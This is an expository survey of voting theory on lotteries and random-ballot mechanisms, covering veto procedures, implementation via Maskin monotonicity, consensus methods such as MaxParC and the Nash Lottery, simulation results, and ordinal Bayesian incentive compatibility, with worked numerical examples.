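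A voter's best reply is to veto the options she likes least among those the others have left. Suppose the others have left *a*, *b* and *d*, which she ranks in that order, and she has one veto. Vetoing *d* gives her a coin toss between *a* and *b*. This dominates the other two coin tosses and the three-way draw she would get by vetoing an option that is already out. So she has a single best reply under SD, whatever her utilities are.

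Since nobody wastes a veto in equilibrium, the voters remove $m-1$ different options, exactly one is left, and again the lottery never takes place. The winner is also Pareto-efficient, because if everyone preferred some option *y* to the winner *x*, the voter who vetoed *y* could veto *x* instead and get *y*.

One of their examples has three voters with one veto each:

- voter 1: *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *d* ≻ *c*
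- voter 2: *c* ≻ *a* ≻ *d* ≻ *b*
- voter 3: *b* ≻ *c* ≻ *d* ≻ *a*

Each of *a*, *b* and *c* is somebody's last choice, so the only equilibrium outcome is *d*. This is Pareto-efficient, but each of *a*, *b* and *c* would beat it by two votes to one. A procedure based on vetoes protects each voter from her worst outcomes, so it can elect an option that would lose a majority vote against every other option.

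The random draw is essential. Suppose voter 1 ranks *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c* ≻ *d*, and voters 2 and 3 both rank *d* ≻ *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c*. Each voter vetoes one option and ranks the others. Without the draw, the surviving option with the most points wins, and ties are broken alphabetically. If voter 1 vetoes *d* and the other two veto *a*, then *b* can win in equilibrium although everyone prefers *a*. Because voters 2 and 3 both veto *a*, neither can bring it back alone. With the draw, the same vetoes lead to a coin toss between *b* and *c*, so voter 2 would rather veto *c* to make *b* certain. Voter 3 can then veto *b* instead of *a*, and *a* wins.

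In a simultaneous procedure, voters can fail to coordinate their vetoes. Voters 2 and 3 both want to remove *c*, their last choice, but one of them has to remove *b* instead. If both veto *c* while voter 1 vetoes *d*, the lottery is held after all, between *a* and *b*. Kirneva and Núñez have in mind small committees whose members know one another's preferences well.

Their equilibria do hold when voters can communicate, because no group can make an agreement to change its vetoes that benefits all its members and that none of them would want to break. They prove that if the game has no lotteries, only a dictatorship can combine this property with Pareto efficiency when there are at least as many options as voters and the set of possible preferences over lotteries is rich enough.

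### Which rules can lotteries implement?

Older research examines which rules can be implemented by some game. The central condition is Maskin monotonicity, named after the economist Eric Maskin. Suppose a rule selects *a*, and voters' preferences then change. If every option a voter now prefers to *a* is one she already preferred to it, the rule must still select *a*. This condition is necessary for implementation because *a* was an equilibrium outcome before the change, so no voter could get something she preferred to *a* by deviating. That is still true after the change, so *a* remains an equilibrium outcome.

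Plurality fails the condition. Suppose three of seven voters rank *a* first, two rank *b* first and two rank *c* ≻ *b* ≻ *a*. Then *a* wins, but if the last two voters move *b* above *c*, *b* wins with four votes, although no voter has moved any option from below *a* to above it.

Maskin proved that, with three or more voters, a game can implement a monotonic rule if the rule also selects any option that all voters but one rank first. *Nash implementation with lottery mechanisms* (Bochet 2006) shows that this extra condition is unnecessary if the game uses lotteries outside equilibrium. When voters have strict rankings and follow SD, a game can implement a rule if and only if the rule is monotonic.

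In Bochet's game, each voter announces every voter's preferences and an option *x* that the rule selects for those preferences. If all the announcements agree, *x* wins. A single dissenter may name another option *b*. If the others' announcement ranks *b* below *x* for her, the game moves a small probability $\varepsilon$ from *x* to *b*. This hurts her if the announcement is true, but if she actually prefers *b*, the new lottery strictly dominates *x* for her, so the false announcement is not an equilibrium. Mixing *b* with *x* also prevents an equilibrium in which one voter dissents and *b* wins. Without the lottery, the dissenter could get *b* itself, and if *b* were everyone else's favourite, nobody else would have a reason to deviate. When *b* has only a small chance of winning, the others will deviate to make it more likely.

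When several voters disagree, Bochet's construction uses the same kind of integer game as Heo and Manjunath's. Majority rule between two options is monotonic, so it was already clear that some game could implement it, even if only an impractical one.

Games with several stages can implement more rules, because a deviation can lead to further choices. Vartiainen (2006), in *Subgame perfect implementation of voting rules via randomized mechanisms*, studies these games for three or more options, assuming expected utility and strict rankings. For rules that use only rankings and can elect any option, the condition is that an option the rule selects must stay selected after preferences change if every voter either ranked it last before the change or ranks it first afterwards.

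No game can avoid this, because any equilibrium that led to *c* before the change is still an equilibrium after it. A voter who ranked *c* last before the change cannot have had a deviation leading to anything else, since she would have taken it. A voter who now ranks *c* first does not want to deviate.

The Borda count violates the condition. If six voters rank *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c* and six rank *c* ≻ *b* ≻ *a*, all three options tie with 12 points. If the second six swap *a* and *b*, *a* has 18 points and *c* still has 12, so *c* is no longer among the winners. But the first six ranked *c* last before the change, and the other six rank it first afterward. Vartiainen proves that every rule that assigns fixed points to ballot positions violates the condition, including plurality. Plurality with a runoff satisfies it, and so does any rule that selects a Condorcet winner when there is one and never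 selects an option that a majority ranks last.

In all these results the intended outcome is a single option, and the lottery only eliminates unwanted equilibria. *Implementation in stochastic dominance Nash equilibria* also covers rules whose intended outcome is itself a lottery. Heo and Manjunath's condition for SD-Nash equilibrium is a version of Maskin's. It requires a rule that selects a lottery *p* to keep selecting *p* after preferences change if, for each voter, *p* still dominates every lottery it dominated before.

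If *p* gives every option a positive probability, the condition does not restrict the rule. Any change in a voter's ranking reverses the order of some pair of options. Moving a little probability from the option that was better under the old ranking to the one that was worse used to produce a lottery that *p* dominated, but now produces one that is better than *p*. So *p* no longer dominates every lottery it did before, and the rule can select a different one.

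A rule that elects the plurality winner with probability 0.99 and otherwise draws one of three options at random is therefore implementable, although plurality itself is not. This lottery is actually held, so an option that everybody ranks last has a 1 in 300 chance of winning.

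## How can a random-ballot fallback make a compromise an equilibrium?

Ten people must choose between the status quo *A*, a motion *B* and an amended motion *C*. Six like *A* best and four like *B* best, but all ten find *C* almost as good as their favourite. If the group seeks a consensus on *C* and takes a majority vote when that fails, the six will block *C*, because they then get *A* for certain, which for them strictly dominates *C* for certain. They will also block *C* if a failed consensus leaves the status quo in place.

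*Some chance for consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2010) uses this example to introduce a different fallback, in which random ballot decides if the group fails to agree. A supporter of *A* who blocks *C* then gets a lottery in which *B* has a 40% chance of winning.

### Two ballots

Each voter secretly names one option on a consensus ballot and one on a fallback ballot. If every consensus ballot names the same option, that option wins. Otherwise, one fallback ballot is drawn at random, and the option on it wins. When all voters name their true favourites on their fallback ballots, a failed consensus leads to the benchmark lottery, $p_0$, which in the example gives probability 0.6 to *A* and 0.4 to *B*.

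The method treats all voters alike and all options alike, so the status quo has no special protection. It also gives groups power in proportion to their size, since any *k* of the *n* voters can guarantee an option a probability of at least $k/n$ by naming it on both ballots, whatever the others do. The four supporters of *B* can therefore keep its chance at 40% or more, so the six supporters of *A* cannot make *A* certain to win.

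### Naming a true favourite is never worse

By Lemma 1 of Heitzig and Simmons, a voter never does worse by naming her true favourite on the fallback ballot. Suppose her favourite is *t* but she was going to name *y*. If she changes *y* to *t* and leaves her consensus ballot as it is, she doesn't affect whether there is a consensus, which depends only on the consensus ballots. Let $\varphi$ be the probability that consensus fails, given the other voters' strategies, which may be random or coordinated. Her change moves probability $\varphi/n$ from *y* to *t* and leaves the other probabilities the same. The new lottery therefore dominates the old one, strictly if $\varphi > 0$.

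The same step undermines deals. If a group agrees that one member will name something other than her favourite, but consensus sometimes fails when she does so, she gains by quietly naming her favourite instead.

The original proof rests on an assumption about favourites. Each voter has an option *t* such that, for every other option *x*, every lottery $\ell$ and every $\lambda$ above 0 and up to 1,

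$$\lambda t + (1-\lambda)\ell \;\succ\; \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\ell .$$

The left lottery is the right one with $\lambda$ of the probability moved from *x* to the voter's favourite, so the left strictly dominates the right. Any voter who has a unique favourite and prefers strictly dominating lotteries therefore satisfies the assumption. The assumption is weaker than SD because it covers only moves of probability to the favourite, so a voter could satisfy it without wanting to move probability from her third choice to her second.

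Lemma 1 fails if the fallback ballots can influence whether the group uses the fallback. In another version of the method, voters also rate every option. The option on a randomly drawn consensus ballot wins if every voter rates it at least as high as she rates the fallback lottery on average. Otherwise, a fallback ballot decides. Voters who maximise expected utility should then report their true ratings, because these only affect the choice between a given option and a given lottery. But they may have a reason to name a false favourite on the fallback ballot. Suppose the four supporters of *B* value *B* at 1, *C* at 0.51, *A* at 0.2 and a further option *D* at 0. The fallback lottery is worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 to them, so they reject *C*. If one supporter of *A* names *D* instead, the lottery is worth only 0.50 to them, and they accept *C*.

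### Where dominance stops

If all voters put their true favourites on the fallback ballots, a voter who expects the other nine to name *C* chooses between *C* for certain and the benchmark lottery. In the table, each voter's utility is 1 for her favourite and 0 for her last choice.

| Voter | Ranking | Running totals of *C* for certain | Running totals of $p_0$ | She prefers *C* if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
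| Supporter of *A* | *A* ≻ *C* ≻ *B* | 0, then 1 | 0.6, then 0.6 | $u(C) > 0.6$ |
| Supporter of *B* | *B* ≻ *C* ≻ *A* | 0, then 1 | 0.4, then 0.4 | $u(C) > 0.4$ |

The two lotteries are incomparable under SD for all ten voters. SD was enough to predict that the supporters of *A* would block under the majority fallback. With random ballot as the fallback, SD can't predict whether voters will block, because that depends on how much each of them likes *C*. A voter's threshold is the share of voters who have the same favourite, so members of a larger faction have to like the compromise more to accept it. If nine voters supported *A* and one supported *B*, the thresholds would be 0.9 for *A*'s supporters and 0.1 for *B*'s.

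The benchmark lottery always gives a voter's favourite a probability of at least $1/n$, from her own ballot, whereas a certain win for any other option gives it none. SD can therefore guarantee that she supports an option over the benchmark lottery only if the option is her favourite. It guarantees that she opposes the option only if she ranks every voter's favourite at least as high as that option, and at least one of them higher. For any other option, a proof of consensus needs an added assumption about strength of preference. Heitzig and Simmons include this assumption in their definition of a potential consensus option, which every voter must like at least as much as the benchmark lottery and at least one voter must like better.

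### Disagreement is an equilibrium too

Suppose $u(C) = 0.8$ for all ten voters. If everyone names *C* on the consensus ballot, nobody wants to deviate, since that would lower their expected utility from 0.8 to 0.6 or 0.4.

But suppose that six voters name *A* and four name *B* on the consensus ballots as well as the fallback ballots. No voter can produce unanimity alone, so she can change the lottery only by naming a false favourite on her fallback ballot, which makes her worse off. These ballots are therefore also an equilibrium, and the benchmark lottery picks the winner.

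If we consider only voters' rankings and deviations by single voters, the failed consensus is a stronger equilibrium than the consensus on *C*. The failed consensus is an SD-Nash equilibrium in the strong sense, whereas the consensus on *C* is one only in the weak sense, because *C* and the benchmark lottery are incomparable.

There are many such equilibria. If there are more than two voters and all of them name their true favourites on the fallback ballots, any pattern of consensus ballots in which no option is named on more than $n-2$ ballots is an equilibrium. A pattern in which a single voter holds out against an option is also an equilibrium if she does not prefer that option to the benchmark lottery. Heitzig and Simmons therefore consider deviations by groups. In the example, all ten voters could switch from disagreement to *C* together, and each would gain 0.2 or 0.4.

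### Which agreements survive deviations by groups?

In the theorem, voters coordinate through a trusted mediator, who draws a complete set of ballots from an agreed probability distribution and privately tells each voter what to submit. Any group, from a single voter to the whole electorate, may plan to depart from this advice and use its own mediator to do so. The original plan is a "very strong correlated equilibrium" if no group has a departure that all its members like at least as much as the plan and at least one likes better.

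Heitzig and Simmons assume four things about each voter's preferences over lotteries:

1. They are transitive and count every lottery as at least as good as itself, but they may be incomplete.
2. The voter has a true favourite, in the sense defined above.
3. If she strictly prefers an option to the benchmark lottery, or the reverse, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportions does not change this.
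4. If she would like to replace some lottery $p'$, as part of a mixture, with the same amount of $p_0$, then she strictly prefers $p_0$ to at least one of the options that $p'$ can produce.

All four hold for any voter who maximises expected utility and has a unique favourite. They also hold for a voter who prefers one lottery to another only when it dominates. (The fourth holds for this voter because we can choose the worst option that $p'$ can produce.) But if all voters had only these SD preferences, there would be no potential consensus option, since an option dominates the benchmark lottery only for voters whose favourite it is. Theorem 1 is therefore consistent with SD, but it applies only when voters also have preferences between lotteries that SD does not rank.

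**Theorem 1.** Suppose that all voters name their true favourites on the fallback ballots and that a potential consensus option exists. Then a plan is a very strong correlated equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Whatever the mediator draws, all voters name the same consensus option, and nobody strictly prefers the benchmark lottery to it.
- No other lottery is at least as good for everyone as the plan's result and better for someone.

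The two conditions are sufficient. The whole electorate can bring about any lottery $\ell$ by agreeing on each option *x* with probability $\ell(x)$, but by the second condition no lottery is an improvement. A smaller group can prevent a consensus but can't create a different one, because at least one voter outside the group still names *x* whenever the mediator says so. The group can therefore only move probability from a mixture of consensus options to the benchmark lottery. If a member gained from this, then by assumption 4 she would strictly prefer the benchmark lottery to one of those options, which the first condition rules out.

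The conditions are necessary. If an equilibrium sometimes ended without a consensus, all the voters could name a potential consensus option in those cases instead, which would be an improvement by assumption 3. If they sometimes agreed on an option *x* although one voter strictly preferred the benchmark lottery, she could block the consensus by naming something else whenever the mediator told her to name *x*. The second condition is necessary because the whole electorate can reach any lottery.

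In the example with $u(C) = 0.8$, the only such equilibrium is that everyone names *C*. Supporters of *B* would block *A*, and supporters of *A* would block *B*. No lottery is better than *C* for both sides, because the utilities of one supporter of *A* and one supporter of *B* add up to 1.6 under *C* but only 1 under *A* or *B*.

However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that such an equilibrium exists. The next example adds two options, *D* and *E*, with the following utilities.

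| Result | Supporters of *A* | Supporters of *B* |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark lottery | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| *C* | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| *D* | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| *E* | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Coin toss between *D* and *E* | 0.725 | 0.68 |

Only *C* beats the benchmark lottery for both sides, but all ten voters prefer a coin toss between *D* and *E* to *C*. The coin toss isn't stable either, because a supporter of *B* does better by refusing whenever the mediator tells her to name *D*. Heitzig and Simmons expect agreement to be likely when one natural compromise stands out. They add that if payments are possible, a majority can often create such a compromise by combining its favourite option with compensation for the minority.

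### Conditional approval

Unanimity is hard to reach in a large group, because one person who insists on her favourite can prevent it. *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) studies methods that also encourage agreement among part of the electorate.

Heitzig and his co-authors start from an existing method, the conditional utilitarian rule. Each voter approves as many options as she likes. A random draw picks one ballot, and of the options approved on it, the one with the most approvals overall wins. If all ten voters approve *C* as well as their favourites, *C* wins for certain. But suppose one supporter of *A* withdraws her approval of *C*. *C* still has nine approvals, so the other nine ballots still elect *C*, while hers now elects *A*. This moves 1/10 of the probability from *C* to *A*, and the new lottery strictly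 dominates the old one for her. The consensus therefore fails even the weak test for an SD-Nash equilibrium. They compare the voters who keep approving *C* to people who pay for a public good while others use it without paying.

Heitzig and Simmons's remedy, in *Fair and efficient collective decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, is MaxParC (Maximal Partial Consensus), a method in which approval is conditional. Voters rate each option from 0 to 100. A voter who rates an option *r* approves it if more than $100-r$ percent of all voters approve it. A rating of 0 means she never approves the option, and a rating of 100 means she always does.

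Each voter's approval now depends on everyone else's. To determine who approves an option, the method sorts the option's ratings from lowest to highest and finds the first that is greater than the percentage of ballots before it. The voter who gave that rating and all voters later in the order approve the option. The method then draws a ballot and proceeds like the conditional utilitarian rule, using total ratings to break ties.

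Suppose voters 1 and 2 like *P* best, voters 3 and 4 like *Q* best, and voter 5 likes *R* best. Each rates her favourite at 100 and the other two at 0. The first four also like a compromise, *Y*, and rate it at 25, while voter 5 rates it at 0. The table shows the count for *Y*, first with these ratings and then after voter 1 lowers her rating of *Y* to 0.

| Place in the order | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Approvals |
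|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of ballots before it | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | |
| Ratings of *Y* at first | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 4 |
| Ratings after voter 1 withdraws | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

At first, *Y* wins with probability 0.8 and *R* with probability 0.2. If voter 1 withdraws, the other three withdraw automatically, and the result is the benchmark lottery, in which *P*, *Q* and *R* win with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If voter 1 finds *Q* and *R* equally bad, she loses by withdrawing as long as she values *Y* more than half as much as *P*.

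### Why one withdrawal brings back the benchmark lottery

Heitzig and Simmons prove the corresponding result for a compromise *y* that everyone prefers to the benchmark lottery. Suppose each of the *n* voters rates her favourite at 100, *y* at some *r* above 0 and at most $100/n$, and everything else at 0. If everyone approves *y*, the share who do not is 0, which is less than *r*, so these approvals are consistent. Since not all voters have the same favourite, *y* has more approvals than any other option and wins for certain.

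If one voter now lowers *y* to 0, at least $100/n$ percent of the voters do not approve it. The others approve *y* only if that share is strictly less than *r*, and *r* is at most $100/n$, so none of them does. Every ballot then elects its owner's favourite, which gives the benchmark lottery. The voter who withdraws has exchanged *y* for $p_0$, just as she would by refusing consensus under the two-ballot method. She is worse off because she prefers *y* to $p_0$, but again we could not have inferred that preference from her ranking alone.

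The protection depends on low ratings. If all ten voters rate *C* at 50 and one of them withdraws, only 10% of the voters do not approve *C*, so the other nine still do, and voters can again gain by free riding. Ratings of 10 or less prevent this, but then one voter who rates *C* at 0 out of carelessness or stubbornness is enough to end the whole agreement.

MaxParC also has equilibria without compromise, such as the one in which every voter approves only her favourite. Heitzig and colleagues therefore look for strong equilibria, in which no group can change its votes in a way that benefits all its members. For three factions that each vote as one player, they prove that there is a strong equilibrium in which a compromise that is good enough for all three is certain to win. If only two factions share a compromise, there is a strong equilibrium in which the compromise wins with a probability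 equal to their combined share of the electorate, and the third faction's favourite wins otherwise. This requires both factions to value the compromise at more than the larger faction's share of their combined membership, which is again one half in the five-voter example.

Separate compromises within two parts of an electorate can be less stable. Heitzig and Simmons give an example with four factions of one, two, two and one voters. The first two factions share one compromise, the last two share another, and each voter values her favourite at 100, her compromise at 75 and everything else at 0. If both compromises go ahead, each wins half the time, so everyone's expected utility is 37.5. The two middle factions can raise theirs to about 46 by approving each other's favourites instead. But if one of them breaks this agreement, it gets about 79 and leaves the other with 12.5, so they have good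 reason not to trust each other.

### Bargaining by formula

The second method that Heitzig and colleagues study is the Nash Lottery, which they adapt from work on the fair division of resources. Voters rate the options, and the method chooses the probabilities $p_x$ that maximise

$$\sum_i \ln\Bigl(\sum_x r_{ix}\,p_x\Bigr),$$

where $r_{ix}$ is voter *i*'s rating of option *x*. The inner sum is the expected rating of the lottery on her ballot. The logarithm makes it very costly to leave anyone with almost nothing. If six voters rate only *A* above 0 and four rate only *B* above 0, the sum is largest when *A* has probability 0.6 and *B* has 0.4.

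Suppose the supporters of *A* rate *C* at *r* and the supporters of *B* rate it at *s*, with each group rating its own favourite at 1 and the other group's at 0. If *C* is certain to win, moving a small probability from *C* to *A* changes the sum at the rate $6(1-r)/r - 4$, which is negative if *r* is above 0.6. Moving it to *B* instead changes the sum at the rate $4(1-s)/s - 6$, which is negative if *s* is above 0.4. Since the logarithm is concave, no other lottery gives a higher sum when both rates are negative. With sincere ratings, *C* therefore wins for certain if both sides prefer it to the benchmark lottery, and nobody has to name a consensus option.

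Ratings need not be sincere, and if both sides rate *C* at 0, neither side can restore it alone. The method also needs numerical optimisation, and it can react oddly when ratings change. In an example from Heitzig and Simmons, one voter rates three options *A*, *B* and *C* at 6, 0 and 2, and another rates them at 0, 12 and 9. Option *B* has no chance of winning. If the first voter raises her rating of *A* to 12, the probability of *B* rises to 50%. Under MaxParC, raising one option's rating can never help another.

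### How often is there a compromise to find?

The equilibrium results assume that enough voters prefer some compromise to the benchmark lottery. Heitzig and Simmons simulated how often this holds. They placed voters and options at random points, and made each voter's utility from an option fall in proportion to either her distance from it or the square of that distance. They found the option that the most voters preferred to the benchmark lottery. The table gives the average percentage of voters who preferred it, for 1,000 voters on a line.

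| Voters' positions | Utility falls with | 3 options | 6 options | 12 options | 24 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | distance | 71 | 79 | 86 | 92 |
| One cluster | squared distance | 77 | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Two clusters | distance | 58 | 65 | 72 | 79 |
| Two clusters | squared distance | 64 | 79 | 91 | 98 |

Distance and squared distance both rank options from nearest to farthest, so each voter's ranking is the same under either measure. The two rows for each set of positions therefore differ only because of strength of preference, which SD ignores. Squared distance makes remote options much worse, so voters are more willing to avoid a lottery that might elect one. When there are only a few options or the electorate is divided, many voters have no reason to join even the broadest compromise.

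The later simulations are much larger and also model how people vote. Heitzig and colleagues compared ten methods in almost three million invented decision problems, using five models of preferences. Some voters voted sincerely, some named only their favourites, some used rules of thumb or trial and error, and some followed the best reply for their faction. Opinion polls came first, then a vote, then a period in which voters could revise their ballots. An earlier version of the study, by Heitzig and Simmons, used 9 to 999 voters and three to nine options.

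On a scale where a voter's last choice scores 0% and her favourite 100%, average satisfaction was about 67% under plurality, approval voting, range voting (which elects the option with the highest total rating) and instant-runoff voting. It was 61% under MaxParC and the Nash Lottery, and 57% under random ballot. The two-ballot method also scored 57%, so its consensus ballot hardly helped, which is unsurprising because a single voter can prevent any compromise by naming her favourite on both ballots.

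| | MaxParC | Nash Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness (entropy), relative to random ballot | 56% | 77% |
| Average probability of the likeliest winner | 69% | 56% |
| Problems in which one option won for certain | 19% | 11% |

Kirneva and Nuñez's procedures never hold their lottery in equilibrium. These methods held one in most of the simulated problems, but they spread expected utility more evenly in some settings. When utilities were independent random numbers, methods that give groups of voters power in proportion to their size did better than majority-based methods on a measure of welfare that penalises inequality. In two of the models that place voters and options in space, majority-based methods did better on that measure, because a central option often suited most voters.

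Heitzig and colleagues argue that the price of fairness is small. In more than 75% of the problems, the gap between the average voter and the worst-off voter under range voting was at least seven times the average utility lost by switching to MaxParC. This compares a loss on average with a gap between people, so whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much weight one gives to equality. A majority of the simulated voters, as one would expect, preferred the results of majority-based methods. (The paper also reports an experiment with human participants.)

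### Voters who do not know one another's preferences

In the ten-voter example, a supporter of *A* needs to know that *A* has six supporters to compare *C* with the benchmark lottery. Börgers and Smith (2014), in *Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules*, drop the assumption that voters know this. Their mechanism is close to the two-ballot method. Each voter submits a ranking and a set of acceptable options. A voter is then drawn at random, and the option she ranks highest among those acceptable to everybody wins. If no option is acceptable to everybody, her favourite wins. Voters may have unequal chances of being drawn, as in any random dictatorship.

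A voter who accepts only her favourite gets either that option for certain or the ordinary random dictatorship. By SD alone, she can therefore always do at least as well as under random dictatorship. Also accepting a compromise is a gamble, and whether it is worth taking depends on her beliefs about the other voters. Börgers and Smith prove that, unless one voter is certain to be drawn, the mechanism has an equilibrium in which no voter's expected utility, given her own beliefs, is lower than under random dictatorship. In some situations, a voter's expected utility is higher. The result covers every finite model of voters' beliefs about one another.

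This is consistent with Hylland's theorem, by which only random dictatorships both satisfy unanimity and never reward a false report. Börgers and Smith keep unanimity but allow a voter's best ballot to depend on her beliefs. Coordination remains a problem, since it is also an equilibrium for every voter to accept only her favourite.

A voter may regret a compromise if she was wrong about how many others share her favourite. Suppose a supporter of *A* values *C* at 0.7 and accepts it because she thinks six of the ten voters like *A* best. If eight actually do, random ballot would have been worth 0.8 to her.

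Börgers and Smith prove that no mechanism can avoid such losses and still improve on random dictatorship. They let equilibrium behaviour depend on voters' beliefs, but not on how the theorist writes those beliefs down. Suppose some mechanism gave a different result from random dictatorship and never made anyone worse off, whatever the voters' true preferences. In some situation, an option *a* would then have a smaller chance of winning than its supporters' combined chance of being drawn. Take one of these supporters, whose second choice is *b*. Replace the voters who do not support *a*, one at a time, with people who like *b* best, rank *a* last and find everything else almost as good as *b*. Each newcomer knows whom she faces and could copy the voter she replaces. Since she cares almost only about keeping *a* from winning, she will not let its chance rise to its supporters' combined chance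 of being drawn. Once everyone has been replaced, random dictatorship would give *a* exactly that chance and *b* the rest. For the supporter of *a* whose second choice is *b*, this lottery strictly dominates the mechanism's result, so the mechanism has made her worse off.

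## What if the uncertainty comes from the other voters and not from the rule?

A voter can face a lottery even when the voting rule involves no randomness, because she usually doesn't know how the others will vote. If she assigns a probability to every combination of their ballots, each ballot she could submit gives every option a probability of winning. She can then use SD to compare her ballots as before, but the comparison depends on her beliefs.

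### Three voters and a plurality vote

Three people vote by plurality, with a random draw to break ties. Voter 1 ranks *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c* and treats the other two votes as independent. The table gives each option's overall chance of winning under two beliefs she might hold about those votes.

| She thinks each of the others will vote for | Her vote | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* or *c*, with probability 1/3 each | *a* | 17/27 | 5/27 | 5/27 |
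| | *b* | 5/27 | 17/27 | 5/27 |
| *b* or *c*, with probability 1/2 each | *a* | 1/6 | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| | *b* | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

In the first row, *a* wins outright if at least one of the others votes for it, which has probability 5/9. If they split between *b* and *c*, which has probability 2/9, all three options tie. The chance of *a* is therefore 5/9 + 1/3 × 2/9 = 17/27.

Under the first belief, the sincere vote strictly dominates a vote for *b*. Under the second, the two lotteries are incomparable, since voting for *b* gives up a 1/6 chance of *a* but cuts the chance of *c* from 5/12 to 1/4. With $u(a)=1$ and $u(c)=0$, a vote for *a* is worth $1/6 + 5u(b)/12$ and a vote for *b* is worth $3u(b)/4$, so *b* is the better vote if $u(b)$ exceeds 1/2. (A vote for *c* is never better than a sincere vote.)

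Switching from *a* to *b* matters only if the others vote for two different options:

- If they vote for *a* and *b*, then *b* wins instead of *a*.
- If they vote for *a* and *c*, a three-way tie replaces a win for *a*.
- If they vote for *b* and *c*, a win for *b* replaces a three-way tie.

The switch lowers the chance of *a* in all three cases. It raises the chance of *c* by 1/3 in the second case and lowers it by 1/3 in the third. The sincere vote therefore dominates exactly when she thinks a split between *a* and *c* is at least as likely as a split between *b* and *c*.

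With probabilities of 1/3 each, the two splits are equally likely, so the first belief barely satisfies dominance. If the voter thinks each of the others votes for *b* with probability 0.34 and for *a* and *c* with probability 0.33 each, switching her vote to *b* lowers the chance of *c* from 0.1837 to 0.1815, and dominance fails. But she gains from switching only if $u(b)$ is above about 0.995.

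### Sincerity given a voter's beliefs

In 1988, d’Aspremont and Peleg, in *Ordinal Bayesian Incentive Compatible Representations of Committees*, turned this comparison into a condition on voting rules. Let $\mu_i(R_{-i}\mid R_i)$ be the probability that voter *i*, whose true ranking is $R_i$, assigns to the others having the rankings $R_{-i}$. If they vote sincerely and she submits $R_i'$, the overall probability of option *x* is

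$$\sum_{R_{-i}} \mu_i(R_{-i}\mid R_i)\; f(R_i', R_{-i})(x).$$

A rule is ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible (OBIC) for given beliefs if, for every voter and every true ranking, the lottery she gets from reporting that ranking ($R_i'=R_i$) dominates the lottery from any other ballot. Sincere voting is then a Bayesian equilibrium for all utilities consistent with the rankings, meaning that each voter's ballot is best given her beliefs.

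A rule that is OBIC for all beliefs is SD-strategyproof. If a lie helped a voter against one combination of ballots, the rule would not be OBIC for a voter who was certain of facing that combination. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) instead requires sincerity for a limited set of beliefs.

### Why many rules pass under uniform beliefs

Majumdar and Sen (2004), in *Ordinally Bayesian Incentive Compatible Voting Rules*, proved that a large class of rules that don't use chance is OBIC if each voter considers all rankings by the other voters equally likely. To qualify, a rule must be neutral, and a winning option must still win if one voter moves it up a place on her ballot. Plurality and the Borda count both qualify with suitable tie-breaking.

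The proof is a counting argument. When all combinations of the other ballots are equally likely, an option's chance of winning is the share of combinations in which it wins. By neutrality, this share depends only on the option's place on the voter's ballot. Moving an option up can't reduce its share, because it still wins in every combination where it won before. The voter's ballot therefore works as it would under a point voting scheme, and voting sincerely is best for her.

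If there are three voters and three options, ties are broken at random, and a voter believes the others are equally likely to cast any ballot, then voting sincerely gives her first, second and third choices winning probabilities of 17/27, 5/27 and 5/27 under plurality. Under the Borda count, the probabilities are 133/216, 58/216 and 25/216. Moving her second choice to the bottom of her Borda ballot only swaps the chances of her second and third choices, which leaves her worse off.

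### Why almost all other independent beliefs fail

Beliefs are independent if a voter's own ranking gives her no information about the others' rankings. Majumdar and Sen found that, for almost all independent beliefs, dictatorships are the only unanimous rules without chance that are OBIC when there are three or more options. The exceptions, which include uniform beliefs, form a set of measure zero.

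Suppose the rule is plurality and all voters expect the others' first choices to follow the same distribution, which gives every option a positive probability. An honest vote is best for a voter with *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c* only if *a* is at least as popular as *b*, and for a voter with *b* ≻ *a* ≻ *c* only if *b* is at least as popular as *a*. Honest voting is therefore best for every ranking only if all three options are exactly equally popular.

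The general proof also starts from two rankings that impose opposite requirements, such as *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c* and *a* ≻ *c* ≻ *b*. A voter with either ranking must not be able to raise the chance of *a* by submitting the other. Since her beliefs are the same in both cases, the chance of *a* must be equal under the two ballots.

Bhargava, Majumdar and Sen (2015), in *Incentive-compatible voting rules with positively correlated beliefs*, illustrate this with two voters. Suppose that when voter 1 submits *abc* (*a* first, then *b*, then *c*), *a* wins if voter 2 submits *abc*, *bca* or *cab*. When voter 1 submits *acb* instead, *a* wins if voter 2 submits *bac* or *bca*. The chance that *a* wins is the same in both cases only if *bac* is exactly as likely as *abc* and *cab* together. Almost any small change in beliefs breaks this equality. Under "generic" beliefs, two different sets of ballots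 from the other voters never have the same probability, so for the chances to be equal, *a* must win against the same ballots in both cases.

*A Foundation for Dominant Strategy Voting Mechanisms* (Mishra, 2014) applies the same reasoning to the top two places, the top three and so on. Swapping two neighbouring options in a voter's ranking can then change the winner only from one of them to the other. If there are at least three options and voters can rank them in any order, unanimity also ensures that moving a winning option up a voter's ranking never makes it lose. No swap can therefore benefit a voter, so the rule is strategyproof and, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a dictatorship.

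The conclusion depends on which rankings voters can have. In one case, the options lie on a line and each voter, comparing two options on the same side of their favourite, prefers the closer one. Mishra still finds that, under generic beliefs, an OBIC rule is strategyproof if moving the winning option up in a voter's ranking never makes it lose, but strategyproof rules in this case need not be dictatorial.

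With only two options, even a perverse rule can be OBIC. In an example from Mishra, three voters elect an option if they are unanimous, and otherwise the option with fewer votes wins. A supporter of *a* who votes sincerely gets *a* unless the other two voters disagree, and if she lies she gets *a* only when they disagree. Voting sincerely is therefore best as long as the other two disagree with probability at most 1/2. This holds, for example, when the three voters support *a* with probabilities 0.49, 0.47 and 0.43.

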